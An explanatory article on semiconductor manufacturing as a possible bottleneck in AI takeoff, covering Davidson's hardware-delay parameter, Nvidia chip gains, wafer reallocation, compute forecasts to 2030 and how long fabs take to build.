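# Semiconductor Fab Construction as a Bottleneck in AI Takeoff

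## What is the hardware delay, and why ask about factories for tools?

The hardware delay is the time between an advance in chip technology and the first sale of chips that use it. It matters to forecasts of AI progress because AI systems run on specialised chips. Some advances reach the market quickly because existing factories can make the new chips. Others require a new chip factory, known as a fab, which takes years to build and equip. The machines in a fab, called tools, come from a small number of companies with factories of their own. If orders for tools exceeded what these companies could make, the hardware delay might include the time needed to build a tool factory as well as a fab.

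In 2023, a reader raised this possibility with Tom Davidson, who had just published a model of AI progress for the funder Open Philanthropy. His model allowed one year for the hardware delay.

### Compute, effective compute and takeoff

Computing work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single sum or product of two numbers. Compute is how much of this work a chip, a data centre or the whole world can do. FLOP per dollar, or FLOP/$, is how much of it a buyer gets for each dollar. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, the document behind his model, gives the example of a customer renting an A100, an Nvidia AI chip, for about a dollar an hour. The chip performs roughly 10^14 FLOP per second, so the customer gets about 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. A chip that did twice the work for the same rent would double FLOP/$.

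Better algorithms also help, because they let developers train an equally capable AI system with fewer operations. Davidson counts this as if the developers had more hardware. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it, so that, in an example from the summary published by Open Philanthropy, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. For the largest training run at any given time, the summary uses this identity:

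effective compute = software × FLOP/$ × dollars spent on FLOP

Because the three terms multiply, their growth rates add, so slower progress in FLOP/$ reduces total growth but does not stop it.

Takeoff, as Davidson defines it, begins when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that automating the tasks would be profitable and that organisations could do it within a year if they gave it priority. The median takeoff in his simulations lasts about three years, so a wait of a year or two for chips is long enough to matter.

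In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson treats the last two terms of the identity, worldwide dollars spent on FLOP and FLOP/$, as stand-ins for the number of chips and compute per chip. He sets aside the fact that a shortage would raise the price of a given chip. World compute can then rise because fabs make more of their existing chips or because each new chip does more. The hardware delay applies only to improvements in the chip. A separate assumption in the model, about how fast the industry can expand its output, governs the number of chips.

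A fab needs tools to add capacity on an old process or to start a new one, so a tool shortage could hurt both. Representing the shortage only as a longer hardware delay misses part of its effect.

### From a chip design to a working server

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia design an AI chip by describing its logic in code, simulating it, and turning it into a layout of transistors and wires. Nvidia owns no fabs, so it sends the finished layout to a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs. Taiwan's TSMC is the foundry for most leading AI chips. Getting from code to a working chip on a test bench typically takes about eighteen months.

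A fab makes chips on silicon wafers 30 centimetres across. One tool lays down a thin film of material. A lithography scanner then projects a pattern of light onto a sensitive coating, and an etcher cuts that pattern into the film. The cycle repeats for each layer, and the whole process takes hundreds of steps over several months. A speck of dirt or a misaligned layer can ruin a chip. The share of working chips on a wafer, called the yield, usually starts low on a new process and rises as engineers track down the causes of defects. Each generation of manufacturing technology, called a process node, has a nominal size such as 3 nm. A new node needs a new recipe and often some tools that the previous node didn't use.

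For decades, each new node made transistors smaller, cheaper and more energy-efficient. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026), manufacturing a given area of chip now costs more than it used to, and shrinking transistors brings almost no further savings in cost or energy. Researchers are looking for other gains, for instance in how data moves within and between chips. This matters for the hardware delay because a gain from a better layout may not need a new fab.

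A processor is of little use for AI without fast memory beside it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this high-bandwidth memory in their own fabs, as stacks of thin memory chips. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and memory stacks on a densely wired base. Server manufacturers put the packages on boards, add networking, power and cooling, and ship the result to a data centre. A shortage at any of these stages can delay the finished machine, even when processor wafers are plentiful.

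Tool makers are one step upstream of the fabs. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells scanners for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the method that prints the finest patterns. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan make much of the equipment that deposits and etches films. These companies buy lasers, vacuum pumps, valves and precision optics from other suppliers, some of which have no real competitor. For example, one German firm, Zeiss, makes the mirrors in ASML's EUV scanners. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, lists both advanced chips and manufacturing equipment among the geographically concentrated supplies on which AI depends.

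An AI chip depends on at least two layers of factories. TSMC can fund and construct a new fab, but the fab can't produce anything until its tools arrive. If a tool maker is already at full capacity, it has to get more output from its existing plants or expand them.

### One year in the Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model is an economic growth model. Its core, according to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, is three production functions, one for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. Each uses capital, human labour and effective compute, and its output helps determine the capital, compute and automation available in the next time step. This creates a loop in which better chips support more capable AI, the AI does more of the hardware research, and the research yields better chips. The research group Epoch AI coded the model and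 built a website, described in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, where visitors can change the parameters and see the results.

The hardware delay comes between research and chips in that loop. According to a footnote in Open Philanthropy's summary, it is included because manufacturers sometimes have to upgrade their fabs or build new ones before they can produce state-of-the-art chips. On the website, the parameter is called "hardware adoption delay" and defined as the number of years between a chip design and its commercial release.

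The best guess for the hardware delay is one year. Visitors can also choose an aggressive value of zero, for design improvements that existing production lines can print almost immediately, or a conservative value of 2.5 years, the time needed to build a new fab.

Davidson has described the one-year delay as an average over improvements that do and do not require new fabs. If every improvement either required a new fab and took 2.5 years or required none and had no delay, a one-year average would imply that 40% required a new fab, because 0.4 × 2.5 = 1. This weighting is only arithmetic on the published values, and Davidson may have reasoned differently, but it shows how the average would respond to a change in its parts.

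The 2.5-year figure for building a fab is near the low end of estimates. Davidson's own quick search, described in the *Takeoff speeds report*, found estimates of two to five years. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* gives two to four years for a cutting-edge fab, at a cost of $10–25 billion. If a fab takes five years and the weights stay the same, the average delay doubles to two years, not counting any wait for a tool factory. The weights could also change. If designers ran out of improvements that existing lines can print, nearly every further gain would need new manufacturing capacity, and the average delay would approach the full time needed to build a fab.

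A fixed delay also matters more when hardware is improving faster, so a delay that hardly matters in ordinary times could matter a great deal in a takeoff. Davidson cites an Epoch estimate that FLOP/$ has been doubling every 2.5 years. At that pace, the chips on sale are behind the newest designs by a factor of about 1.3 after a one-year delay and 2 after a 2.5-year delay. In his research model, FLOP/$ can double roughly every nine months once spending on hardware research has grown rapidly for many years. The same two delays would then leave buyers behind by factors of about 2.5 and 10.

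### Three waits that are easy to confuse

The parameter stops at commercial release, which is an early milestone. A company can put a chip on sale when it has a few thousand working units, and a few thousand units do almost nothing to the world's supply of compute. It helps to keep three waits apart:

- the wait until the first chips are on sale, which is the hardware delay proper;
- the wait until fabs make the chips in volume;
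- the wait until the new chips hold a large share of installed compute, meaning the total computing power of the AI chips in use.

Volume depends on the ramp, the period in which a new line climbs from its first wafers to full output at good yield. Engineers have to reduce defects while more tools arrive, and the supply of memory and packaging has to grow at the same pace. The same reader asked Davidson whether the model had another parameter for the time needed after release to produce hundreds of thousands of chips and build a supercomputer from them. Davidson replied in the comments on *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that it did not. He added that it would still take months or years after the delay for the new chip to make up a significant fraction of the world's total FLOP per second.

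The model partly represents the wait for installed compute, because it keeps each year's production separate from the accumulated stock of chips. When production starts to grow faster, growth in the stock catches up only after a lag. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson says that this lag makes takeoff slightly slower.

In one of his estimates, Davidson assumes that the world's stock of chips equals two years of production. Suppose also that annual chip production stays flat, no old chips leave service, and the new chip has twice the compute of the old one. If every fab could switch to the new chip overnight, the new chips would hold half of installed compute after one year. If the fabs instead switch at a steady pace over two years, the new chips reach half after two and a half years. This lag adds to the hardware delay.

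If the new chip is ten times as powerful as the old one, the new chips make up half of installed compute little more than a year into the same two-year switch. Rapid hardware gains therefore make each year spent waiting for the first chips a bigger loss, but they also mean that fewer new chips are needed to raise total compute by a given amount.

Tool makers could affect these waits differently. The first chips need one working line, and a tool maker can probably supply the machines for it by moving that customer up the queue. Volume production needs many more of the same machines. If the new technology relies on existing tools, a shortage of tool factories would therefore mostly delay the ramp, and the one-year parameter could stay about right even if the time until the chips mattered grew much longer. If the technology needs a kind of tool that nobody makes yet, the first sale is delayed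 too.

### The question about tool factories

The reader asked whether, if hardware efficiency made quick and large gains, the delay for a new fab could be significantly longer than the model's estimate, because someone would also have to build factories to make the fab's tools. The comment suggested that "ASMI", and not just TSMC, might need to build. ASMI is ASM International, a Dutch company whose tools deposit thin films on wafers. The reader may have meant ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography scanners, but the point holds for either company, because a shortage of either kind of tool would hold up a fab.

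Davidson agreed and explained that the one year was an average over improvements with and without new fabs. Neither he nor the reader estimated the extra time. If it were two years for every improvement that needs a new fab, those improvements would take 4.5 years to arrive instead of 2.5. On the weights worked out above, the average delay would then rise from one year to 1.8, since 0.4 × 4.5 = 1.8. A model that uses a single average cannot show whether all hardware gains arrive a little late or design gains arrive on time and new nodes arrive very late.

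The condition about quick gains matters because tool makers expand their plants in ordinary times too, and their customers need not notice as long as the tool makers can see orders coming. Delays start when orders rise faster than the tool makers had planned for. Davidson thinks something like this is likely during takeoff. He expects a "wake up", when governments and large companies grasp how much advanced AI could be worth. The *Takeoff speeds report* argues that from then on, the world's compute will be limited by how quickly industry can design and manufacture better chips, and no longer by how much buyers will pay. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson also lists the immense complexity of the supply chain among the reasons why AI progress might be slower than he expects. The reader's comment is about how long it would take to expand one part of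 that chain.

The reader also asked whether longer delays would change the relative importance of hardware and software in takeoff. Davidson said they would make software more important. A developer can run a better algorithm on chips already in a data centre, so software can keep adding to effective compute while new hardware is delayed.

A hardware delay can also slow software progress, because researchers need compute to run the experiments that test new algorithms. Davidson's model allows for this constraint, and how much a hardware delay slows takeoff depends a good deal on how tight the constraint is.

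## How much can compute grow without new factories?

The AI compute the chip industry adds in a year is the number of wafers it devotes to AI chips multiplied by the compute it gets from each wafer. Both numbers can rise without new factories. Engineers can design chips that do more with the same area of silicon, and foundries can sell AI companies wafers that used to go to phone makers. The larger these gains are, the less it matters in the short run that fabs and tools take years to build.

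The table below ranks the main gains by how much new plant and equipment they need, starting with the least. The times run from the decision to pursue a gain to the first sale. The times and sizes are rough estimates.

| Source of gain | What it needs | Time to first sale | Size of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-precision arithmetic | Software, if chips already support the number format | Weeks to months | Up to 2x each time the number of bits halves |
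| Wafers moved from phones and PCs | An AI chip already designed for the same process | About four months | At most 1.7x at 3 nm in 2026, and 1.2x in 2027 |
| New chip design on an existing process | Design work | About two years | 1.2–2.5x the arithmetic per wafer, and more for some uses |
| Older fabs | A chip designed for the older process | Four months for an old design, two years for a new one | An extra eighth to a half, once |
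| New tools in an existing cleanroom | Tools and free floor space | Perhaps a year, if tools are available | 5–10% where the floor is nearly full |
| New process in a new fab | A building, tools and a new recipe | Two to five years | About 1.3x per process node, plus the extra wafers |

Most of the two years it takes to develop a new chip is design work, which Davidson's hardware delay excludes. The rest is manufacturing, testing and perhaps a round of corrections, which together probably take four months to a year.

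### How much of Nvidia's progress came from design

Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips are a good test of what design alone can do, because these successive generations use almost the same manufacturing process. Epoch AI lists Hopper under TSMC's 4N process and Blackwell under 4NP, both refinements of TSMC's 5 nm technology. Rubin, the newest generation, moves to 3 nm. The older A100 is included for comparison.

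| Generation | First sold | TSMC process | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere (A100) | 2020 | 7 nm | 312 |
| Hopper (H100) | 2022 | 4N | about 1,000 |
| Blackwell | 2024 | 4NP | 1,000–2,000 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 3 nm | about 5,000 |

The H100's speed comes from *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay on training compute. The other speeds come from *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a podcast interview with Dylan Patel. Patel runs SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the chip industry.

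Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has broken down a longer run of progress. In *NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), a keynote at the Hot Chips conference, he looked at inference, which means running a model after training. A single Nvidia chip had become about a thousand times faster at it in ten years, and he put this down to four things:

- number formats with fewer bits (about 16x);
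- instructions that do more arithmetic at once (about 12.5x);
- better manufacturing, from 28 nm to 5 nm (about 2.5x);
- sparsity, which means skipping multiplications by zero (about 2x).

The four factors multiply to 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, where such factors add, manufacturing accounts for only 13% of the gain. The largest factor is number formats. An 8-bit number takes up a quarter of the memory of a 32-bit number, and the circuit that multiplies two of them is much smaller, so more of these circuits fit on a chip. The gain from instructions comes from lower overhead. A processor spends energy fetching and decoding each instruction, and an instruction that multiplies whole blocks of numbers spreads that energy over many operations.

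This is Nvidia's accounting of its own products, and it counts an 8-bit operation as equal to a 32-bit one. Smaller transistors also made room for some of the extra arithmetic circuits, so part of the gain attributed to design depended on manufacturing. But even if manufacturing contributed two or three times as much as Nvidia's accounting shows, most of the gain would still have come from other sources.

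A later version of the slides, on the National Academies website, extends the comparison to Blackwell. The total rises to about 5,000x over twelve years. Number formats now account for 32x and manufacturing for 3x, and die size, the area of silicon in each chip, adds a new factor of 2. Dividing the new factors by the old ones gives the gains from Hopper to Blackwell, which are 2x from number formats, 1.2x from manufacturing and 2x from die size. Their product, 4.8x, is close to the fivefold rise in peak speed on the slides.

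The die-size factor doesn't increase total compute when wafers are scarce, because a Blackwell package joins two large dies where Hopper had one and so uses about twice as much silicon. The gain per wafer was therefore about 2.5x, nearly all of it from a switch to 4-bit arithmetic. For a developer whose model needs 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, the gain per wafer was about 1.2x. Shrinking number formats further can't yield many more such gains, since four bits can be halved only twice before reaching one.

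Peak arithmetic speed, however, leaves out much of what designers improved. According to Patel, Blackwell is about twenty times as fast as Hopper at running two large open models, DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5, when each user receives 100 tokens (pieces of words) a second. Both models use 8-bit numbers, so 4-bit arithmetic doesn't explain the difference. Communication between chips explains much more of it. DeepSeek's developers have spread their model over 160 processors, which constantly exchange data. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips, and perhaps a tenth of that between racks. A design that keeps more of the traffic on the fast links does more computation with the same amount of silicon.

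The factor of twenty applies to one task at one speed, and Patel gives no equivalent for training. According to a November 2026 entry on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, 8-bit compute capacity grew 2.6x in a year, while capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x on an index that also counts memory and communication. By this broader measure, improvements outside raw arithmetic therefore added a smaller factor, about 1.8.

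Rubin improves on Blackwell through both better design and a newer manufacturing process. It does 16-bit arithmetic 2.5x as fast as Blackwell's upper speed, with two large dies per package in both cases. In Dally's breakdown, four process steps from 28 nm to 4 nm gave a 3x gain, or about 1.3x per step. If the move to 3 nm gave the same, design contributed about 1.9x. Most of Rubin's gain would then come from design, but Nvidia can deliver it only on 3 nm wafers, which every other AI chip company also wants.

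### Moving wafers from phones and PCs to AI

Phone processors and AI chips on the same process are made with the same tools, so a foundry can switch from one to the other without building anything. Epoch AI estimates that going from logic wafer to finished AI chip takes about sixteen weeks. If AI chips use a share *s* of the wafers, switching all the rest to AI chips would multiply AI chip output by 1/*s*.

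In 2025, AI chip production seemed to have plenty of room to grow by taking wafers from other products. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used about 12% of the world's 3.2 to 3.5 million 3–5 nm wafers that year. Giving them all of these wafers would have multiplied their output by more than eight. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to consume 77% of wafers used for AI processors in 2025* reports a projection of 688,000 AI wafers for the year, about a fifth of Epoch's total. That would leave room for a fivefold increase, though the two counts may not cover the same processes.

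In practice, neither increase was possible. The same four companies already used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, so extra logic wafers alone could have raised their output by about 10%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that logic constrained production less at the time because AI companies could outbid other buyers for wafers instead of waiting for new capacity.

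AI chip companies have since outbid other buyers for much of the existing capacity. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), a SemiAnalysis analysis, provides the latest estimate. All the main families of AI chips are moving to TSMC's 3 nm process in 2026, and it estimates that AI takes just under 60% of that process's output that year and forecasts 86% for 2027. Reallocating all the remaining output to AI could therefore multiply AI output at 3 nm by about 1.7 in 2026 and by less than 1.2 in 2027. The industry already plans most of this gain, since the rise from 60% to 86% is itself reallocation.

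The jump from 12% to 60% is partly due to the figures counting different things. The 60% covers only 3 nm and includes the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI servers. The 12% covers a wider range of processes and excludes those supporting chips and every designer outside the top four, according to the notes to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. On Epoch's definition, the share in 2026 is probably still well below half. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026), a post on a small hardware blog, cites a projection that AI wafer shipments will grow elevenfold between 2022 and 2026, or about 80% a year. If AI wafers grew by 80% in 2026 and the total stayed the same, the share would rise from 12% to about 22%.

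In theory, that would still leave room for more than fourfold growth. But a company can't print a 3 nm design on a 5 nm line without laying it out again, and some of the other customers on those lines make chips that AI data centres also need. For the chips on sale in 2026 and 2027, the 3 nm share is the better guide to possible growth.

Patel goes further and claims that no more capacity can be shifted from phones and PCs. This seems too strong, since his own firm's analysts expect phone chips to use 437,000 wafers of 3 nm capacity in 2026. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving a quarter of those wafers would yield about 700,000 more Rubin processors, or 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7 chips, given enough memory and packaging. Moving 5% would yield about 100,000 Rubins.

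Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin systems needs about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm. At that rate, a quarter of the phone wafers would supply 2 gigawatts, and all of them would supply 8. He expects the United States to add about 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2026, so even ending production of 3 nm phone chips would provide a one-time addition of less than half that year's growth.

Contracts also slow the transfer. Apple has long-term agreements with TSMC, so its orders fall only after a delay. But the shift is far along. According to a SemiAnalysis analysis of Apple's partnership with TSMC, smartphones fell from 46% to 29% of TSMC's revenue, while high-performance computing, which includes AI, rose from 36% to 58%.

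### Older fabs and spare floor space

Older fabs are attractive in a tool shortage because they already have their tools. Patel's interviewer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argued that the industry could fall back on 7 nm, the process behind the A100. Fabs can make 7 nm chips without EUV scanners by exposing the same layer several times with an earlier kind of lithography. He said that Nvidia's chips had improved only about threefold between the A100 and Blackwell at equal numerical precision, and that some of the gain came from design improvements that engineers could apply to the older process. He guessed that there were about as many 7 nm wafers as 3 nm ones and that each 7 nm wafer would perform perhaps half as well. If those guesses are right, old fabs might supply chips for another 50 or 100 gigawatts of computing.

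Patel agreed that this could happen if compute became valuable enough to justify the higher cost and power consumption. He doubted that the loss would be as small as half. The A100's designers optimised it for 16-bit arithmetic, while later chips concentrate on 8-bit and 4-bit formats, so a comparison at 16 bits understates the later chips' advantage. A new 7 nm chip could adopt the modern formats, but each die would still hold less compute, so the developer would have to spread a model over more dies and send more of the data across the slow links between chips and racks. Joining more dies in one package helps, and Huawei has done this with its Ascend processors. But chip companies can do the same at 3 nm, so it doesn't remove the older process's disadvantage.

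In the table of Nvidia chips, a Rubin package reaches about 5,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second with two dies, or 2,500 per die, against 312 for the A100's single die of similar size. A wafer of A100s therefore provides about an eighth as much computing power as a wafer of Rubins. If 7 nm and 3 nm wafers are equally plentiful and AI could have all of them, old fabs would add between an eighth (using the A100 design) and a half (on the interviewer's assumption) to the computing power from 3 nm fabs. Slow communication would push the useful gain towards the lower end. Most 7 nm lines also have customers already, so using them for AI would again mean reallocating existing capacity.

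Chipmakers can also clear out old fabs and reuse the space. According to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, TSMC plans to wind down production at two fabs that use small wafers and use the space to support its leading-edge work. Re-equipping a fab takes time, but it avoids some of the construction.

TSMC has run out of cleanroom space. Chiam and colleagues report that it must build more before it can install more 3 nm tools, and that it will not meet demand in full for about two years. In the meantime, it is running its lines above their nominal capacity and sending some process steps to other fabs. Patel, reconstructing events from supply-chain data, says that when Google asked for more chips late in 2025, TSMC could offer perhaps 5–10% more for 2026. His account suggests that a foundry has little slack when its cleanrooms are full.

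### Putting the gains together

Suppose the industry opens no new fab for one chip generation, about two years. On favourable assumptions, the new design yields 2.5x the arithmetic per wafer, AI's share of 3 nm wafers rises from 60% to 100% (a 1.7x gain), and TSMC gets 10% more from its existing lines. Yearly output of AI compute would then rise 4.7x over the two years, or about 2.2x a year. On unfavourable assumptions, with a design gain of 1.2x, a starting share of 86% and 5% more from existing lines, it would rise less than 1.5x over the same period.

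Old fabs and better communication between chips could raise either total, and a memory shortage could lower both. The next generation would have fewer sources of growth in any case, because AI companies can take the phone makers' wafers only once. After that, even a design gain of 2.5x every two years is growth of about 1.6x a year.

### How quickly a better chip takes over

These are increases in yearly output, so their effect on installed compute depends on how large each year's output is compared with the chips already in use.

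Suppose that installed compute is 100 units and a new design gives three times as much compute per wafer. Suppose also that wafer output stays constant, fabs switch to the new chip at once, and all old chips stay in use. If production used to add 100 units a year, it now adds 300. After one year the stock is 400 units, and the new chip accounts for 75% of it. If production used to add only 20 units a year, it now adds 60. The new chip makes up 60 of 160 units (37.5%) after one year and 120 of 220 (about 55%) after two.

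A delay therefore reduces installed compute more when the stock turns over quickly. If the new chip arrived a year late, installed compute at the end of that year would be 200 units instead of 400 in the first case, a loss of half, and 120 instead of 160 in the second, a loss of a quarter.

Recent growth is closer to the first case. If compute capacity grew 2.6x in a year, as Epoch AI reports, then 160 of every 260 units at the end of the year were new. Repeating that output the next year would add about 62 units for every 100 already installed. If the same wafers were used for a chip three times as good, they would add about 185 units, and the new chip would make up about 65% of installed compute after a year. When compute is growing this fast, a design that needs no new fab can make up most of installed compute before a new fab could be finished.

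The assumption that old chips stay in use also looks reasonable while compute is scarce. Patel has seen AI companies sign new two- to three-year contracts to rent H100s for up to $2.40 an hour. The chips cost about $1.40 an hour to deploy, so their owners have little reason to switch them off.

### Will chip supply hold back training before 2030?

In a technical supplement to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that limits on chip production are significant but unlikely to stop the largest training runs from growing at current rates until 2030, if investment is sustained. They don't expect new fabs to appear quickly, because a fab usually takes three to five years to build. They argue that a leading AI company can keep growing in the near term by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips, citing an estimate that a single company holds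 between 10% and 40%. They add that trends in chip production would allow a training run with 100,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, while current growth rates would need 10,000 times.

These numbers leave a tenfold margin, but they all come from one earlier study. They resemble the results of *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (Sevilla et al., 2024), an Epoch AI study of power, chips, data and communication delays. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's 2 × 10^25, would probably be feasible by 2030. For chips alone, Epoch AI expected enough capacity to devote the equivalent of 100 million H100s to training. That would support 9 × 10^29 FLOP, about 45,000 times GPT-4's compute but less than half of the Safety Report's figure. The estimates ranged from 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents, and the low end would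 support only 5,000 times GPT-4's compute, half of what the trend requires.

The margin also depends on what "current rates" means. Growth of 10,000x between 2023 and 2030 is about 3.7x a year, but the Safety Report says elsewhere that training compute has been growing 5x a year. Seven years at that rate gives about 78,000x, which is more than Epoch's central estimate for chips.

So far, training runs have kept up with the slower of these rates. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2022 and that the largest models of 2024 took about 3 × 10^26, an increase of 3.9x a year. The cluster grew from about 24,000 chips to 100,000, and each chip was about three times as fast.

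Epoch's 2024 study correctly identified packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the obstacles at the time. But TSMC raised its packaging capacity almost fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also reported in November 2026 that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs had doubled in one quarter of that year, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Even without further growth, Broadcom alone would ship 8 million a year, so 100 million by 2030 no longer looks unrealistic.

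Leading-edge logic has since run short too. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* traces this to TSMC's capital spending, which fell in both 2023 and 2024 while the big cloud companies were sharply increasing theirs. The Safety Report's condition that investment continues therefore has to cover the foundries as well as their customers.

A company can make up for some of this by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but not for long. If the largest training run grows 4x a year and total capacity grows 2.6x, the run's share of the total has to rise by about half each year. A company with 10% of the world's AI chips in late 2026 would need 40% a little over three years later, around the start of 2030. A company that already had 40% would need every AI chip in the world after about two years. Longer training runs could extend these timelines a little, but the Safety Report's conclusion holds only for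 a few leading companies and only until about the end of the decade. It doesn't apply to the world's total compute, which doesn't grow when one company takes a larger share.

*Slowdown After 2028* also predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* forecasts a slowdown because larger data centres take longer to build. For the largest single systems, power may be a harder limit than chips. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* describes an Epoch projection that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips and 9 gigawatts. Epoch thought that a company could probably get the chips, but no existing industrial site uses that much power.

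## How long does it take to build a fab and reach full output?

A company that already has a working manufacturing process needs roughly three to five years to build a leading-edge fab and bring it to full output. TSMC chief executive C.C. Wei said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that construction takes two to three years and ramping up production takes another one to two.

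### The stages of building a fab

The table lists the stages in order. The ramp time comes from Wei. The other times are rough estimates, and those for the stages from shell to qualification assume an experienced company in East Asia.

| Stage | Main work | Time | What can overlap with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site and permits | Buying land, getting approvals, arranging power and water | A few months to three years or more | Design of the building |
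| Shell | Foundations, frame, walls and roof | 8–12 months | Orders for tools |
| Cleanroom and utilities | Air filters, power, purified water, gas and chemical pipes | 6–9 months | The last months of work on the shell |
| Tool installation | Moving in, connecting and adjusting the first full set of tools | 6–12 months | Cleanroom work in other parts of the building |
| Qualification | Trial wafers and reliability tests | 3–6 months | Installation of further tools |
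| Ramp | More tools, fewer defects, more wafers | 1–2 years | Sales of the first chips |

The four stages from shell to qualification would take 23 to 39 months if done one after another. Builders overlap them, and the average fab starts production in about 22 months.

A suitable site is hard to find. According to *No Permits, No Fabs*, John VerWey's 2021 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a fab can occupy hundreds of acres, use five million gallons of water a day and consume as much electricity as 50,000 homes. It also has to be well away from railways, airports and busy roads, because vibration disturbs the tools.

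Permitting varies more in length than any other stage. In the United States, a Clean Air Act permit for a large project can take 12 to 18 months, although the Environmental Protection Agency aims for six. VerWey also warns that a federal subsidy could trigger a full environmental review, which took 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018. That average covers 1,276 projects of all kinds, and Congress has since exempted many subsidised fabs. Singapore avoids much of this wait by preparing industrial estates with roads and power in advance.

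The shell accounts for 20–40% of the cost of a new fab. Inside it, contractors build the cleanroom, where filtered air keeps dust off the wafers. They can finish the cleanroom in sections, so the first tools can move in while work continues on the rest.

Installing the tools requires more specialised workers than building the shell. VerWey notes that a single EUV scanner arrives in 40 freight containers, which fill 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Technicians have to reassemble each machine, connect it to power, vacuum, gas and cooling lines, and adjust it until its results are consistent. The tools also have to arrive on time, and some have long lead times.

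During qualification, engineers run trial wafers through the whole process and test the resulting chips. Each wafer takes about three months, so they can complete only about four consecutive full trials a year. They learn faster from partial trials that cover a few steps, but these don't show how all the steps work together.

"Volume production" is the start of the ramp. TSMC's 2 nm process entered volume production in the last quarter of 2025 and provided 3% of the company's sales in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Wei expects yearly 2 nm capacity to more than double again in 2027.

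### Why estimates of building time differ

VerWey has the broadest data, drawn from an industry database called the World Fab Forecast. It covers 635 greenfield (completely new) fabs that started construction in 1990 or later and reached production by December 2020. On average, they took 682 days, or about 22 months, from the start of construction to the start of production.

| Region | Average days from construction start to production | Months |
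|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 | 19 |
| South Korea | 620 | 20 |
| Taiwan | 654 | 21 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 | 23 |
| China | 701 | 23 |
| Americas | 736 | 24 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 | 26 |

The market research firm TrendForce attributes the 736-day average to the United States, but the figure covers all of the Americas. According to VerWey, fabs in the United States took 665 days on average in the 1990s and 918 in the 2010s, a rise of 38%. Over the same period, the number of new American fabs fell from 55 to 22.

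Average building times fell in both Taiwan and China in the 2010s. Taiwan's average had risen from 610 days in the 1990s to 703 in the 2000s, then fell to 642 in the 2010s. China's fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s, when companies built 95 fabs there. Chip manufacturing became much more complex over these decades in every country, so complexity alone can't explain the American slowdown. Permits and a shortage of recent building experience are more likely causes.

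VerWey's averages exclude the time for permits and preparation, and they stop when production starts, before most of the ramp. They also exclude extensions to existing fabs, which TSMC and Samsung build often. The cut-off in December 2020 makes the last decade look a little faster than it was, because a fab that started construction in 2018 was included only if it was finished within about three years. Most of the 635 fabs were also simpler than a modern 3 nm plant.

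McKinsey's *Semiconductors have a big opportunity—but barriers to scale remain* uses a later milestone. It puts the time from the start of construction to volume production at 28 to 32 months in East Asia, 40 to 50 in Europe and more than 50 for some American fabs. It attributes the American delays to permits and construction problems. Neither the United States nor Europe had built fabs on this scale for decades, so contractors had to hire workers with little experience building them.

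Exyte, a German company that designs and builds fabs, says building one takes 19 months in Taiwan and 38 months in the United States. Because Exyte is a builder, it probably counts the time until it hands over the finished building.

| Source | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exyte | Construction | Finished building (probably) | 19 months in Taiwan, 38 in the United States |
| VerWey | Construction | First production | 22 months on average |
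| McKinsey | Construction | Volume production | 28–32 months in East Asia, over 50 for some American fabs |
| Wei | Construction | End of the ramp | 3–5 years |
| Wei, for a new process | Development of the process | High-volume production | 5–7 years |

In East Asia, most of the difference between VerWey's and McKinsey's estimates comes from their different endpoints. VerWey's averages for Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are 7 to 13 months shorter than McKinsey's range, which is about the time from the first production wafers to volume production. In the United States, VerWey's figure for the 2010s is 30 months and McKinsey's is 50, a gap too large for the endpoints to explain. McKinsey's figure describes the slowest recent projects, while VerWey's is an average over a decade.

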